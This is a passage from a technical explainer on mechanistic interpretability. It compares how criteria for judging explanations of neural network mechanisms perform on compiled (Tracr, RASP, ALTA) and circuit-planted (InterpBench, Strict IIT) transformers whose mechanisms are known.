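# Comparing explanation criteria on neural networks whose mechanisms are known

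## What is compared, and why the mechanism must be known

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers examine the numbers inside the network as well as its answers, and propose explanations, which are claims about which algorithm the network runs and which of its parts carry out each step. They judge these explanations by several competing criteria. Some criteria score an explanation by how well it predicts the effects of tampering with the network, some by how short it is, and some by how strong a performance guarantee one can prove from it. Nobody has settled which of these criteria identifies true explanations. Researchers can test this on networks whose mechanisms they already know, because they can tell which explanations are true before scoring them.

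### Inside a transformer

Most current work concerns transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words, or plain numbers in small research models) and outputs a score for every token that might be the answer. Its weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input. People design the training procedure, but they don't write the algorithm that ends up in the weights, so researchers have to look for it.

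The network first turns each token into a list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. Components in each layer take their input from this list and add their output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream at a given position in the sequence is the sum of the starting values and everything the components have added so far. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this additive structure as central, since it lets a researcher split the whole computation into contributions from separate components.

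A standard layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes what share of attention each available position gets, then adds a mix of information from those positions, weighted by their shares. The MLP applies a fixed nonlinear transformation to the numbers at each position separately. Heads are usually described as routing information, and MLPs as transforming it and retrieving stored facts, but these are only tendencies.

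In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, for example, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with one attention head and no MLP to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found from the weights that the head gives each number roughly 3.4 times the attention of the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. The largest number therefore dominates the output.

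### What an explanation claims

That last finding has two parts, *what* the algorithm is and *where* in the network it sits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) requires both of any mechanistic explanation. Its example is a vision network that recognises rectangles. One might claim that certain modules detect edges, others detect right angles, and a final component checks for four right angles. If the claim didn't name the modules, it would only describe a way to recognise rectangles, which might have nothing to do with this network.

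The "where" is usually given as a circuit, the subset of components and connections said to carry out the task. A circuit is only half an explanation, because a list of heads doesn't specify what the heads compute. Either half can be wrong on its own. Someone could describe the right algorithm but assign it to the wrong heads. Someone could also get the algorithm wrong, for example by claiming that the network above finds the largest of the four numbers by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. A tournament always gives the right answer, so checking inputs and outputs would not expose the mistake. Exposing it requires looking inside the network, along with a criterion for judging whether that inspection has succeeded.

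### Why a criterion is hard to check

A circuit proposed for some behaviour of a language model could score well because it is right or because the criterion is lenient. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that validating a checking procedure requires seeing whether it separates true circuits from false ones in practice, but nobody knows the true circuits for the models people care about.

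The common workaround is to treat a circuit that humans found by careful study as if it were the true mechanism. The best-known example is the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The task is to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Gupta and colleagues point out that this circuit does not fully account for the model's behaviour, so it is not guaranteed to be the one the model uses. Grading a criterion against it looks circular, because the grade mostly measures agreement with earlier researchers who relied on similar criteria.

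Good scores don't seem to converge reliably on one explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same algorithmic task and reached two explanations of the same model that both looked valid but proposed contradictory mechanisms. *Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in the field, raises a similar worry that a near-perfect match between network and algorithm can be spurious, because the optimiser used to search for the match may have created it.

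With a known mechanism, this sort of failure becomes visible. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, took networks with known circuits and built rival circuits of equal size by swapping some components out and others in. A standard intervention-based score sometimes put a rival above the known circuit even though the rival reproduced the network's answers less well. On an ordinary network, a researcher following the score would have reported the rival as the discovery. (Their yardstick for "less well" is the share of unseen prompts on which the circuit matches the full network's answer while everything outside the circuit takes values from other prompts. So it tests one consequence of being the right circuit, and a wrong circuit could still pass.)

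### Three families of criteria

Causal faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation predicts the network's behaviour under interventions on its parts. A researcher might run the largest-number network on a sequence whose maximum is 40, but replace the head's output with its output on a sequence whose maximum is 51. If the explanation is right, the network should now return 51. A weaker check is to ablate everything outside a circuit, replacing those activations with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, and see whether the behaviour survives. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for circuit analysis, presents this check as the final judgement on a circuit. Such criteria are meant to separate components that produce the behaviour from components that only carry correlated information. They also matter for control, because anyone who wants to change a model by altering one component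 needs to know what the alteration will do. However, Barez and colleagues warn that a causally validated mechanism does not automatically give reliable control.

The compression criterion addresses a different problem, which is that an explanation as long and tangled as the network explains very little. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) treats an explanation as a message from which someone must reconstruct the network's activations to within an agreed error. Its description length is the number of bits in the message, and all else equal, shorter is better. The limit on error is essential because without one, the best explanation of any network would be an empty message. The paper applies this idea to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary, but the principle is general.

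Proof bounds are for people who want a guarantee. Intervention tests typically cover a sample of inputs, and a network might behave differently on the rest. Gross and colleagues therefore use an explanation to prove a minimum for a network's accuracy over all inputs. They then measure how close that minimum is to the real accuracy and how much computation the proof takes. At one extreme, an empty proof shows only that accuracy is at least zero. At the other, running their network on all of the nearly 17 million possible sequences of four numbers gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network. A good explanation lets the proof skip most of those cases and still establish a minimum reasonably close to the real accuracy. Gaps in the explanation can lower this minimum a lot, because the proof must assume that whatever the explanation leaves out reduces accuracy as much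 as it could.

### Accuracy and simplicity are separate demands

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's explanatory-virtues framework gives a reason to doubt that these three families measure the same thing. They ask which of two competing explanations one should prefer, and collect answers from four traditions in the philosophy of science: the Bayesian, Thomas Kuhn's, David Deutsch's, and the nomological, which values general laws. An explanation qualifies for comparison only if it concerns the network itself, refers to real entities inside it, traces a step-by-step causal chain and makes predictions that could fail. They then use the virtues to rank the explanations that qualify.

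Accuracy, in their framework, is how probable the explanation makes the data already observed. Simplicity can be measured by the number of entities the explanation posits, the number of bits needed to state it, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently, so the results of scoring by compression can depend on which measure is used.

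Their clearest example of accuracy without simplicity is the complete record of every calculation a network performs on an input. This record is perfectly accurate and meets all the conditions for a valid explanation, but it is a bad explanation because it compresses nothing and offers no new predictions. A much simpler explanation sorts inputs into a few clusters and predicts that the network treats each input like a typical member of its cluster. This is short, but it traces no causal chain and won't be very accurate for a complex model. So you can infer little about an explanation's simplicity from its accuracy, or the reverse, and improving one sometimes reduces the other.

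In these terms, causal faithfulness mainly tests accuracy, including accuracy under intervention, and description length tests simplicity. A proof bound tests both, since its tightness reflects accuracy and the brevity of the proof reflects simplicity. Two criteria can therefore disagree about an explanation even when both work as intended, which complicates any comparison.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi go further and hold that the virtues are reliable indicators of truth. This is a substantial claim, especially for simplicity, because there is no obvious reason for training to produce the mechanism that is shortest to describe. For ordinary networks, the claim rests on philosophical argument and analogy with other sciences. On networks whose mechanisms are known, researchers can at least check whether the shorter of two equally accurate explanations tends to be the true one. Barez and colleagues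 describe the framework as still largely conceptual and call for concrete protocols. Their own proposal has five dimensions (attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability) but includes neither description length nor proof, so there is still disagreement about what to measure.

### Three senses of "known"

Researchers get known-mechanism models in three ways, and the certainty differs a good deal between them.

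Researchers can compile a network whose mechanism is known. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, converts programs in a small language called RASP directly into transformer weights, with no training. The program determines both the algorithm and its location in the network, so the only doubt about the mechanism is whether the compiler is correct. However, compiled transformers look very little like trained ones. Gupta and colleagues note that most weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero, and a criterion that works on them may work because of this sparsity.

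Researchers can plant a circuit by choosing its components beforehand and training a network to compute with only those. InterpBench is a collection of 86 such networks. Most of them take their circuits from compiled programs, so the role of each component can be recovered, and *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses this to annotate 163 components across 84 circuits. But the evidence that the networks use only their planted circuits comes from tests. Gupta and colleagues trained their main models until they passed every intervention check on held-out data, yet when they later ablated components with zeros, some outside the planted circuits affected the output. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Because interventions were also used to certify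 these circuits, comparing criteria on them presumably favors the intervention-based ones.

Researchers can also train a small network normally and work out its mechanism afterwards, as Gross and colleagues did with the largest-number task. This is the most natural of the three kinds of network, but we know its mechanism with the least certainty, because the "known" mechanism is itself an explanation that people accepted because of ablations and close reading of the weights. Gross and colleagues call their own account "not fully faithful to the model internals". The contradictory explanations from Chughtai's and Stander's teams also belong to this category, and either one alone might have been accepted as the known mechanism.

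### How a comparison proceeds

To compare criteria, a researcher first obtains a model in one of these ways and states how far to trust the supposed mechanism. The researcher then scores explanations of the model under each criterion. Some of these explanations must be false, preferably close to the true one, because a criterion that gives the true explanation a high score may give every explanation a high score. Geng and colleagues set a good example by using rival circuits of equal size, so that a circuit can't score higher just by including more of the network.

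Next the researcher checks whether each criterion ranks the true explanation above the false ones, and where the criteria disagree. The last step is to judge how far the result applies to larger models. Gupta and colleagues concede that their networks are very small and run one algorithm each, but they regard them as a worst-case test, meaning that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model. That seems mostly right, but a method can also fail on an artificial network because of quirks specific to that network. For instance, they found unusually small gradients in their planted models, which may explain why some gradient-based search methods did poorly there.

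## Compiling a program into a transformer

Compiled transformers have the most certain mechanisms of the three kinds. They are usually compiled from a program in RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language), which Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Each RASP operation corresponds to something an attention head or an MLP can do.

### RASP

A RASP program works on whole sequences. It starts with two, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions, counted from 0), and builds all others from these. An elementwise operation applies one function separately at every position, as an MLP does. For example, on the input "hello", the test `tokens == "l"` gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 0.

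Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, move information between positions. `select` applies a yes-or-no test to every pair of positions to determine where each position reads from. `aggregate` then averages a sequence over the selected positions. Together they match an attention head, with `select` setting the attention pattern. To reverse a word, each position selects the position equally far from the other end, and the "average" over that single position is the letter there. Another operation, `selector_width`, counts how many positions each position selects. If every letter in "hello" selects all copies of itself, the counts are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1.

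RASP also has some of a transformer's limits. A program can't repeat a step as many times as the input requires, because a standard transformer has a fixed number of layers. Weiss and colleagues used RASP to work out how many layers and heads a task needs. To get a working network, they trained one, and in one case they also trained its attention patterns to match the program's. That network reached 99.9% accuracy, but its internal computation could still have differed from the program's. Tracr removes this doubt by computing the weights directly from the program.

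### From three lines of code to a network

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its compiler with the program `frac_prevs`, which computes at each position the fraction of tokens so far that equal "x".

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "x a c x", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second makes each position select itself and everything before it. The third averages `is_x` over those positions, so the output is 1/1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4.

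Tracr turns such a program into weights in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph. Here `tokens` feeds `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` feed `frac_prevs`.
2. It lists the values each variable can take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are. With at most four tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 or 1. (The compiler's list sometimes includes values that never occur.)
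3. It translates each operation into a component. `is_x` becomes an MLP, and the `select` and `aggregate` lines together become one attention head.
4. It assigns the components to layers so that each variable exists before anything needs it. The method is a rule of thumb and may use more layers than necessary.
5. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, and reserves that subspace through every layer.
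6. It writes out the weight matrices, merging components that share a layer.

A variable's subspace depends on how the programmer encodes the variable. A categorical variable gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable gets a single dimension that holds the number. An MLP that maps categories to categories is a lookup table, which is why Tracr needs the list of values from step 2.

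The compiled `frac_prevs` network has a 14-dimensional residual stream. Twelve dimensions hold the input (the token, its position and a constant 1), and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Two of the four layers are unused because the architecture must start with attention and alternate attention and MLP layers.

| Stage | Variable it writes | Values on "x a c x" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | tokens, positions, constant | the input itself |
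| Attention 1 | none | |
| MLP 1 | `is_x` | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| Attention 2 | `frac_prevs` | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| MLP 2 | none | |

The attention step is slightly approximate because a real head can't give a position exactly zero attention. It turns scores into shares by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Tracr therefore gives selected positions a score of 100 and the rest a score of 0. At the token "c", three positions score 100 and the final "x" scores 0, so each of the three gets almost exactly 1/3 of the attention. Tracr also puts an extra token at the start of every input and gives it a score of 50. That token gets almost no attention when a position has selected anything and nearly all of it when the position has selected nothing, which lets the network imitate an empty RASP selection.

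The same arithmetic explains why Tracr supports joining two selections with "or" only in simple cases, although RASP lets a programmer do it. If the head added the two sets of scores, positions that passed both tests would score 200 and positions that passed one would score 100. The exponential would then put practically all the attention on the first group, even though "or" should treat both groups alike. Lindner and colleagues prove that, outside special cases, no single head can do better. They could have avoided the problem with extra MLPs but chose not to, partly because each selection in the program would then no longer match one head in the network. That match is useful for testing explanations because it makes the location of each step easy to state.

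### What is certain and what is not

For `frac_prevs`, we know both the algorithm and which components implement it. The algorithm is the three-line program. MLP 1 computes `is_x`, and the head in the second attention layer computes the running fraction.

This knowledge is precise enough to distinguish a variable that the network uses from one that only carries the same information. After MLP 1, the original token dimension and `is_x` both show whether a token is "x" in the residual stream. A search for correlated activations would find both. But the attention head averages only the values of `is_x`, so changing `is_x` at that stage affects the output and changing the token dimension does not.

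All of this depends on the compiler working correctly. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) found in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* that Tracr fails with an error on some valid programs and mistranslates some others that average numerical variables. Users can catch the mistranslations by comparing the network's outputs with the program's.

A deeper limit is that the weights don't determine a unique program. Tracr merges consecutive elementwise operations, so a program that first marked every token other than "x" and then flipped the marks should compile to the same network as `frac_prevs`, and its extra variable would have no location in that network. Thurnherr and Riesen give another example, in which one program takes the absolute value of a count and another replaces negative values with zero. A count is never negative, so the two operations give the same result.

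How components are grouped is also partly a matter of choice. Lindner and colleagues compile a program that subtracts the running fraction of closing brackets from that of opening brackets. Tracr places the indicator variables for both bracket types in one MLP layer and both fractions in the next attention layer. That MLP can be correctly described as one component with two jobs or as two components. A fair test of explanation criteria has to count all such alternative descriptions as true, or it would penalise a criterion for accepting a correct explanation that the programmer didn't write.

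Thurnherr and Riesen's main experiment gives some idea of how common these alternatives are. They generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a separate transformer to translate the compiled weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, 73% of the transformer's translations gave the same outputs as the original and 26% matched its code exactly, so almost half behaved correctly but used different code. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% were exact duplicates.

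However, a program in that 73% can match the outputs and still be the wrong explanation, as with the knockout tournament. Presumably some of the recovered programs are rewordings that compile to the same weights, and others are different algorithms. Recompiling each program and comparing the weights would separate the two groups.

### How compiled models differ from trained ones

The decompiler had an easy task because its inputs were mostly zeros arranged in regular blocks, whereas training produces dense weights with no obvious layout. Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in giving every variable its own dimensions, so a researcher can often read the mechanism directly from the activations. Their attention is all-or-nothing across the selected positions. Tracr's networks omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most real transformers, and they can't represent computations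 that merely make some next tokens more probable than others.

Lindner and colleagues therefore regard success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for an interpretability tool, and Gupta and colleagues take a similar view of success on their planted circuits. The tidy construction of compiled models can also favour one explanation criterion over another.

The most important property missing from compiled models is probably superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. To produce it, Lindner and colleagues compressed the residual stream of their compiled models into fewer dimensions. They applied a single matrix wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream, and trained only that matrix, both to give correct outputs and to make each layer's output match that of the original layer.

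The `frac_prevs` network worked essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. With 8 dimensions, `is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the input dimension for "x" mostly kept separate directions. The dimensions for the other letters disappeared, since the task doesn't require distinguishing "a" from "c". The directions for the position variables overlapped, which fits earlier findings that features overlap more readily when they are rarely active together. The directions for `is_x` and the input dimension for "x" also overlapped somewhat, apparently because they carry nearly the same information.

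Compression made the networks more realistic but their mechanisms less certain. Lindner and colleagues also compressed a program that sorts a list by counting, for each number, how many are no larger, and then moving the number to that place. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, yet its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). It seems to have replaced the categorical encoding of the target place with a single number. Arguably only the encoding changed and the algorithm survived, but the compiler's labels no longer described the network exactly, even though training had rewarded staying close to the original.

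There is some evidence that ordinary training can produce RASP-like mechanisms too. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in the standard way, rewrote each one as a very long program in a RASP dialect, and removed the parts that had little effect on its predictions. A four-layer network trained to find the most frequent character became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which they cut to 3. They counted a short program as a success if it matched the network's predictions on at least 90% of inputs.

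This worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 formal languages on which the networks could handle inputs longer than those in training. It failed for the six tasks and languages on which they couldn't. RASP programs therefore look like a reasonable model of some trained networks, but networks that generalise well are a favourable sample.

### Program collections and later compilers

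Comparing criteria takes more than one compiled program, but RASP is awkward to write. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) is a collection of 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers. Most of the programs use between 3 and 10 RASP functions, though the longest uses 43, and the largest network has 2.7 million parameters. Each program had to compile, pass Tracr's validator and give correct answers on 1,000 test inputs, both as code and as a network. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend the collection for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them, because its weights are so unlike trained ones.

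They had hoped that language models would write the programs, but GPT-4-turbo succeeded on only 57 of the 101 in their test set. This has since become less of an obstacle. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 set transformer weights directly in code, with no compiler and no training. It built two networks for each of 13 algorithmic tasks, and all 26 answered every one of 2,000 unseen examples correctly. One of the networks finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly replacing them with their difference and the smaller number.

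Mehta and colleagues also asked the model to describe its best network for each task in at most 200 words, then had a fresh session rebuild the network from the description. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks were fully accurate and averaged 1.74 times as many parameters as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for networks rebuilt without a description. This suggests that the descriptions captured something about the design as well as the task. But accuracy and size don't show that two networks share a mechanism, and an agent's account of its own weights is weaker evidence than a compiler's fixed translation rules.

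The ALTA language and compiler (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) extend the range of programs researchers can compile. ALTA supports loops by reusing the same weights in every layer. It also replaces Tracr's lookup tables, which need an entry for every combination of values, with a list of only the rules a program uses. One ALTA program has more than 10<sup>60</sup> possible combinations of variable values but compiles to MLPs with fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions.

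Shaw and colleagues wrote three programs for parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s. Two pass a running answer along the string, one position per layer, and differ in how they represent position. The third counts all the 1s with one attention head and checks whether the total is even. All three compiled networks are perfectly accurate, so the program for one can serve as a false explanation of another. For example, the counting program correctly predicts the answers of a network that passes a running answer along, but it describes the wrong mechanism.

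The parity experiments also provide evidence on whether the shortest explanation tends to be true. Shaw and colleagues removed every rule that the training examples didn't require, which left 7 rules in the better running-answer program and 31 in the counting program. But transformers trained normally on the task behaved like the counting program. They handled strings somewhat longer than those in training but failed on strings with more 1s than any in training. Training seemed to favour the algorithm that needs fewer layers over the one with fewer rules. This evidence comes from the networks' mistakes rather than their weights, but it is a reason not to assume that training finds the shortest program under any particular measure.

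Neither Tracr nor ALTA produces networks with the normalisation that current language models use. Normalisation rescales the activations at each position by a factor that depends on all of them, so a stored 5 might reach the next component as 0.5 or 50. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) avoids this problem by storing a known reference number beside each value. Normalisation rescales both equally, so their ratio stays the same. Sah used this method to compile circuits for six-digit arithmetic into two pretrained language models, Granite 4.2 3B and Qwen 3.5 4B, and reports accuracies of 99.17% and 100%.

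If this single-author result holds up, researchers could test criteria on a known circuit inside a model whose other mechanisms are unknown. The circuit would still be unusually easy to isolate, because Sah adds new dimensions to the residual stream for it instead of making it share the existing ones. *Tracr-Injection* (2025) instead trains a pretrained model to reproduce a compiled algorithm's internal representations, so it is less certain where in the model the algorithm ends up.

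## Training a chosen circuit into a network

Training a chosen circuit into a network is a compromise between compiling a network and training one normally. The resulting weights resemble those of an ordinary network much more than Tracr's do, but without a compiler's guarantee, researchers have to test whether the network runs the chosen program.

### Interchange intervention training

The usual way to train a chosen circuit into a network is based on a method that Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). They wanted to build human knowledge about a task into a network, partly to help it generalise better. Others later used the method to make test cases for interpretability.

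The method relies on interchange interventions, in which a network runs on one input (the base) with some of its activations set to the values they have on a second input (the source). The earlier example, in which the largest-number network received a head output from another sequence, was an interchange intervention. An interchange intervention on a program runs it on the base input with one of its variables set to the value it has on the source input.

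Interchange intervention training (IIT) has four steps:

1. Write a program for the task and map each of its variables to one or more components of the network.
2. Pick a base input, a source input and a variable.
3. Swap that variable in the program, swap the mapped components in the network, and compare the two outputs.
4. Adjust the network's weights to bring its output closer to the program's, then repeat with new inputs.

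The loss, which is the measure of error that training reduces, is:

```
L_IIT = sum over b, s of  Loss( IntInv(P, b, s, V), IntInv(N, b, s, Π(V)) )
```

Here P is the program, N the network, b the base, s the source and V the variable. Π(V) is the set of components mapped to V, and IntInv gives the output after the swap. The inner Loss can be any ordinary error measure, such as the squared difference.

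If this loss is zero for every variable and every pair of inputs, the program is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that the two give the same output after every mapped swap. There are usually too many pairs to check, so researchers test a sample and report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the two outputs match.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a tiny network that decides whether two inputs are both true (1 for true, 0 for false). It has two hidden units:

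```
h1 = 0.45·x1 + 0.05·x2
h2 = 0.05·x1 + 0.50·x2
answer "true" if h1 + h2 > 1
```

This network answers correctly on all four inputs. The program has one variable for each input, and these variables map to h1 and h2. Suppose the base is (false, true), the source is (true, false), and we swap in the first variable from the source. The program now has "true" from the source and "true" from the base, so it answers "true". The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.50 from the base, gets 0.95, and answers "false". The network and the program disagree on six of the 32 possible swaps, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25%. A single training update raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's answers on the four inputs when nothing is swapped.

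After the update, h1 still had a weight of 0.05 on the second input. An IIA of 100% therefore shows that the final answers match after every swap, but it doesn't show that each unit holds only the variable mapped to it. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies IIT to patients with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different mappings can give different results.

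### Components outside the mapping

IIT never intervenes on components that have no variable mapped to them. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this problem using a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. The network can produce only correct outputs and pass every IIT swap while the other two components still affect its output.

This could happen, for instance, if the network's output is the sum of three components, where the mapped one computes 3x and the other two compute x + 1 and 1 − x. The total is always 3x + 2. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 4, swapping the mapped component gives 12 + 2 + 0 = 14, which is also the program's answer after the swap. Swapping the second component instead gives 3 + 5 + 0 = 8, although the right answer for the base is 5. The outside components also supply the "+ 2", so the mapped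 component doesn't contain the whole computation.

Strict IIT, the version that Gupta and colleagues propose, adds a strictness loss:

```
L_strict = sum over b, s of  Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) )
```

U is a component outside the mapping, and y_b is the correct answer for the base. The network is now penalized whenever a swap outside the circuit changes its answer. A third loss, the behaviour loss, measures the network's errors when there is no intervention. Training reduces all three losses, each with its own weight.

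In trials on four tasks, the best results came when the strictness loss had half the weight of the other two losses. Lowering its weight gave components outside the circuit more influence on the output, while raising it made the circuit follow the program less well.

However, the strictness loss does not force outside components to do nothing. In the 3x + 2 example, training could make both outside components always output 1. No swap would then change the answer, but the two components would still supply the "+ 2". Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which is relevant to their later results.

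### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used Strict IIT to train the 86 InterpBench networks, 85 of which have circuits from Tracr programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, and the other 59 come from TracrBench. The remaining network has a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit from GPT-2. The main evaluation covers 16 of the Tracr-based networks, with some results for the indirect-object network.

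For each Tracr program, the compiled network serves as the program P and supplies the target outputs. The new network has up to four attention heads, while the compiled one usually has one or two, so some heads are left outside the circuit. Each compiled head maps to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each compiled MLP maps to that layer's MLP.

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until they reached 100% IIA and 100% strict IIA on held-out inputs. Strict IIA is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged. Networks they added later came close. For example, one that counts how often each token occurs reached 99.92% IIA and 99.62% strict IIA.

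The indirect-object network's program finds a repeated name, passes it on, and then raises the score of every other name. Each step maps to a whole layer, so its location is known less precisely than in the other networks.

Even in the Tracr-based networks, Strict IIT constrains each head and MLP only as a whole. A head's effect could come mainly from where it attends, mainly from what it copies, or from a mixture of the two. InterpBench therefore can't settle disputes between explanations at that finer level.

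Planting also fails fairly often. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) applied the same training procedure to 30 candidate networks based on TracrBench programs and kept only the 8 that passed its check. These programs may have been harder than average, since InterpBench already included 59 from the same collection. Still, a set of successfully planted circuits probably over-represents algorithms that transformers learn easily. Wider benchmarks mix synthetic and pretrained models, as MIB does according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026).

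### Checks on the planting

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the circuits were in place by measuring each component's node effect, the share of swaps at that component that lead to a wrong answer. For tasks with numerical outputs, they counted any swap that changed the output by 0.05 or more. Components outside the circuit should have an effect near zero.

Networks trained with plain IIT failed this check because several outside components had large effects. The Strict IIT networks were much more like the compiled ones. In 14 of the 16 main networks, no outside component had an effect above 1%. In the other two, the largest outside effect was 4% for a network that extracts unique tokens and 9% for `frac_prevs`, the running-fraction program from the previous section. Inside the circuit, the median component had an effect of 100% in 11 of the networks. But in the network that returns its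 input, at least one circuit component had no effect, so a planted circuit can include parts that do nothing.

Gupta and colleagues also ran this test on GPT-2, using the indirect-object circuit that researchers found by hand. Components in that circuit had an average effect of 2.8%, against 0.9% for the rest, and some outside components had larger effects than some inside. These averages exclude the MLP in the first layer, which had an effect of 99.9% but which the original study of the circuit did not examine. The planted circuits therefore have far clearer boundaries than this one, which the field has often used as ground truth.

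Gupta and colleagues then compared planted networks with networks trained normally on the same tasks. They first compared the weight distributions using KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. To compare how the networks respond to damage, they used ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), a search method that removes connections when interventions on them have little effect. They ran it at a range of thresholds, replaced every rejected component with its average value, and recorded the accuracy each time. If two networks respond similarly, their accuracies should rise and fall together across the thresholds.

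| Compared with a normally trained network | KL divergence of weights (`frac_prevs`) | Correlation of accuracies (average of 5 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Strict IIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Both training methods produce networks that resemble normal ones much more closely than Tracr's do. Plain IIT's networks are slightly closer than Strict IIT's, though Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support any substantial claim. The weight comparison is weak evidence of realism, because shuffling a network's weights would destroy its mechanism without changing the weight distribution. The correlations are more informative, but they come from only five tasks.

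### The zero-ablation result

Strict IIT trains networks to pass swap tests, so passing more of them is not very strong evidence. Gupta and colleagues therefore repeated the node-effect test with two interventions not used in training. When they replaced components with their average values, essentially only the circuit components mattered. When they replaced them with zeros, components outside the circuit also mattered in 8 of the 16 main networks, so they concede that the circuits may not be entirely true.

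The numbers vary a lot between tasks. The first three columns below give the largest effect of any single outside component. The last two give the network's accuracy when all outside components are ablated together.

| Task | Swap | Mean | Zero | Accuracy, all set to mean | Accuracy, all set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running fraction of "x" (`frac_prevs`) | 9% | 9% | 43% | 0% | 13% |
| Opening minus closing brackets | 0% | 0% | 100% | 53% | 25% |
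| Extract unique tokens | 4% | 4% | 11% | 89% | 54% |
| Detect spam keywords | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Classify emojis by sentiment | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Constant contributions probably explain much of the gap between mean and zero ablation. If a component always outputs 1, replacing that output with its average changes nothing, but replacing it with zero removes something the network relies on. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the components outside the circuit with large zero-ablation effects had small activations that hardly varied. They also mention exceptions, such as an MLP in a word-counting network, whose role they don't understand.

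If the components outside a planted circuit supplied only constants, the circuit would be a nearly correct explanation of the network, since everything that depends on the input would happen inside it. It would be correct to say that only the circuit responds to the input, but not that the circuit could work alone, because it would still need those constants.

The spam network gives a separate reason to distrust zero ablation. Zeroing components in its circuit changed none of its answers, although swapping them had an effect of 100%. Zeroing one component outside the circuit changed 10% of answers, so someone who looked only at zero ablation would have picked the wrong component.

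The joint ablations are stronger evidence that components outside the circuit affect the output. Setting all of these components to their averages cut the `frac_prevs` network's accuracy to 0%, although doing this to any one of them changed at most 9% of its answers. Accuracy rises to 84% if errors of up to 0.25 are accepted, but that allowance is generous because the correct outputs are fractions between 0 and 1. On the 14 classification tasks, accuracy under the same joint ablation ranged from 63% to 100%.

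Gupta and colleagues point out that ablating many components at once can produce combinations of activations that don't arise in normal use. Small errors from several components could also add up to more than the 0.05 tolerance. Or the outside components may compensate for each other, so that removing one has little effect but removing all of them has a large one. Ablating everything outside a circuit is a common way to judge it, and a researcher who relied on this test would reject the planted circuit for `frac_prevs`.

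### What search methods show about the networks

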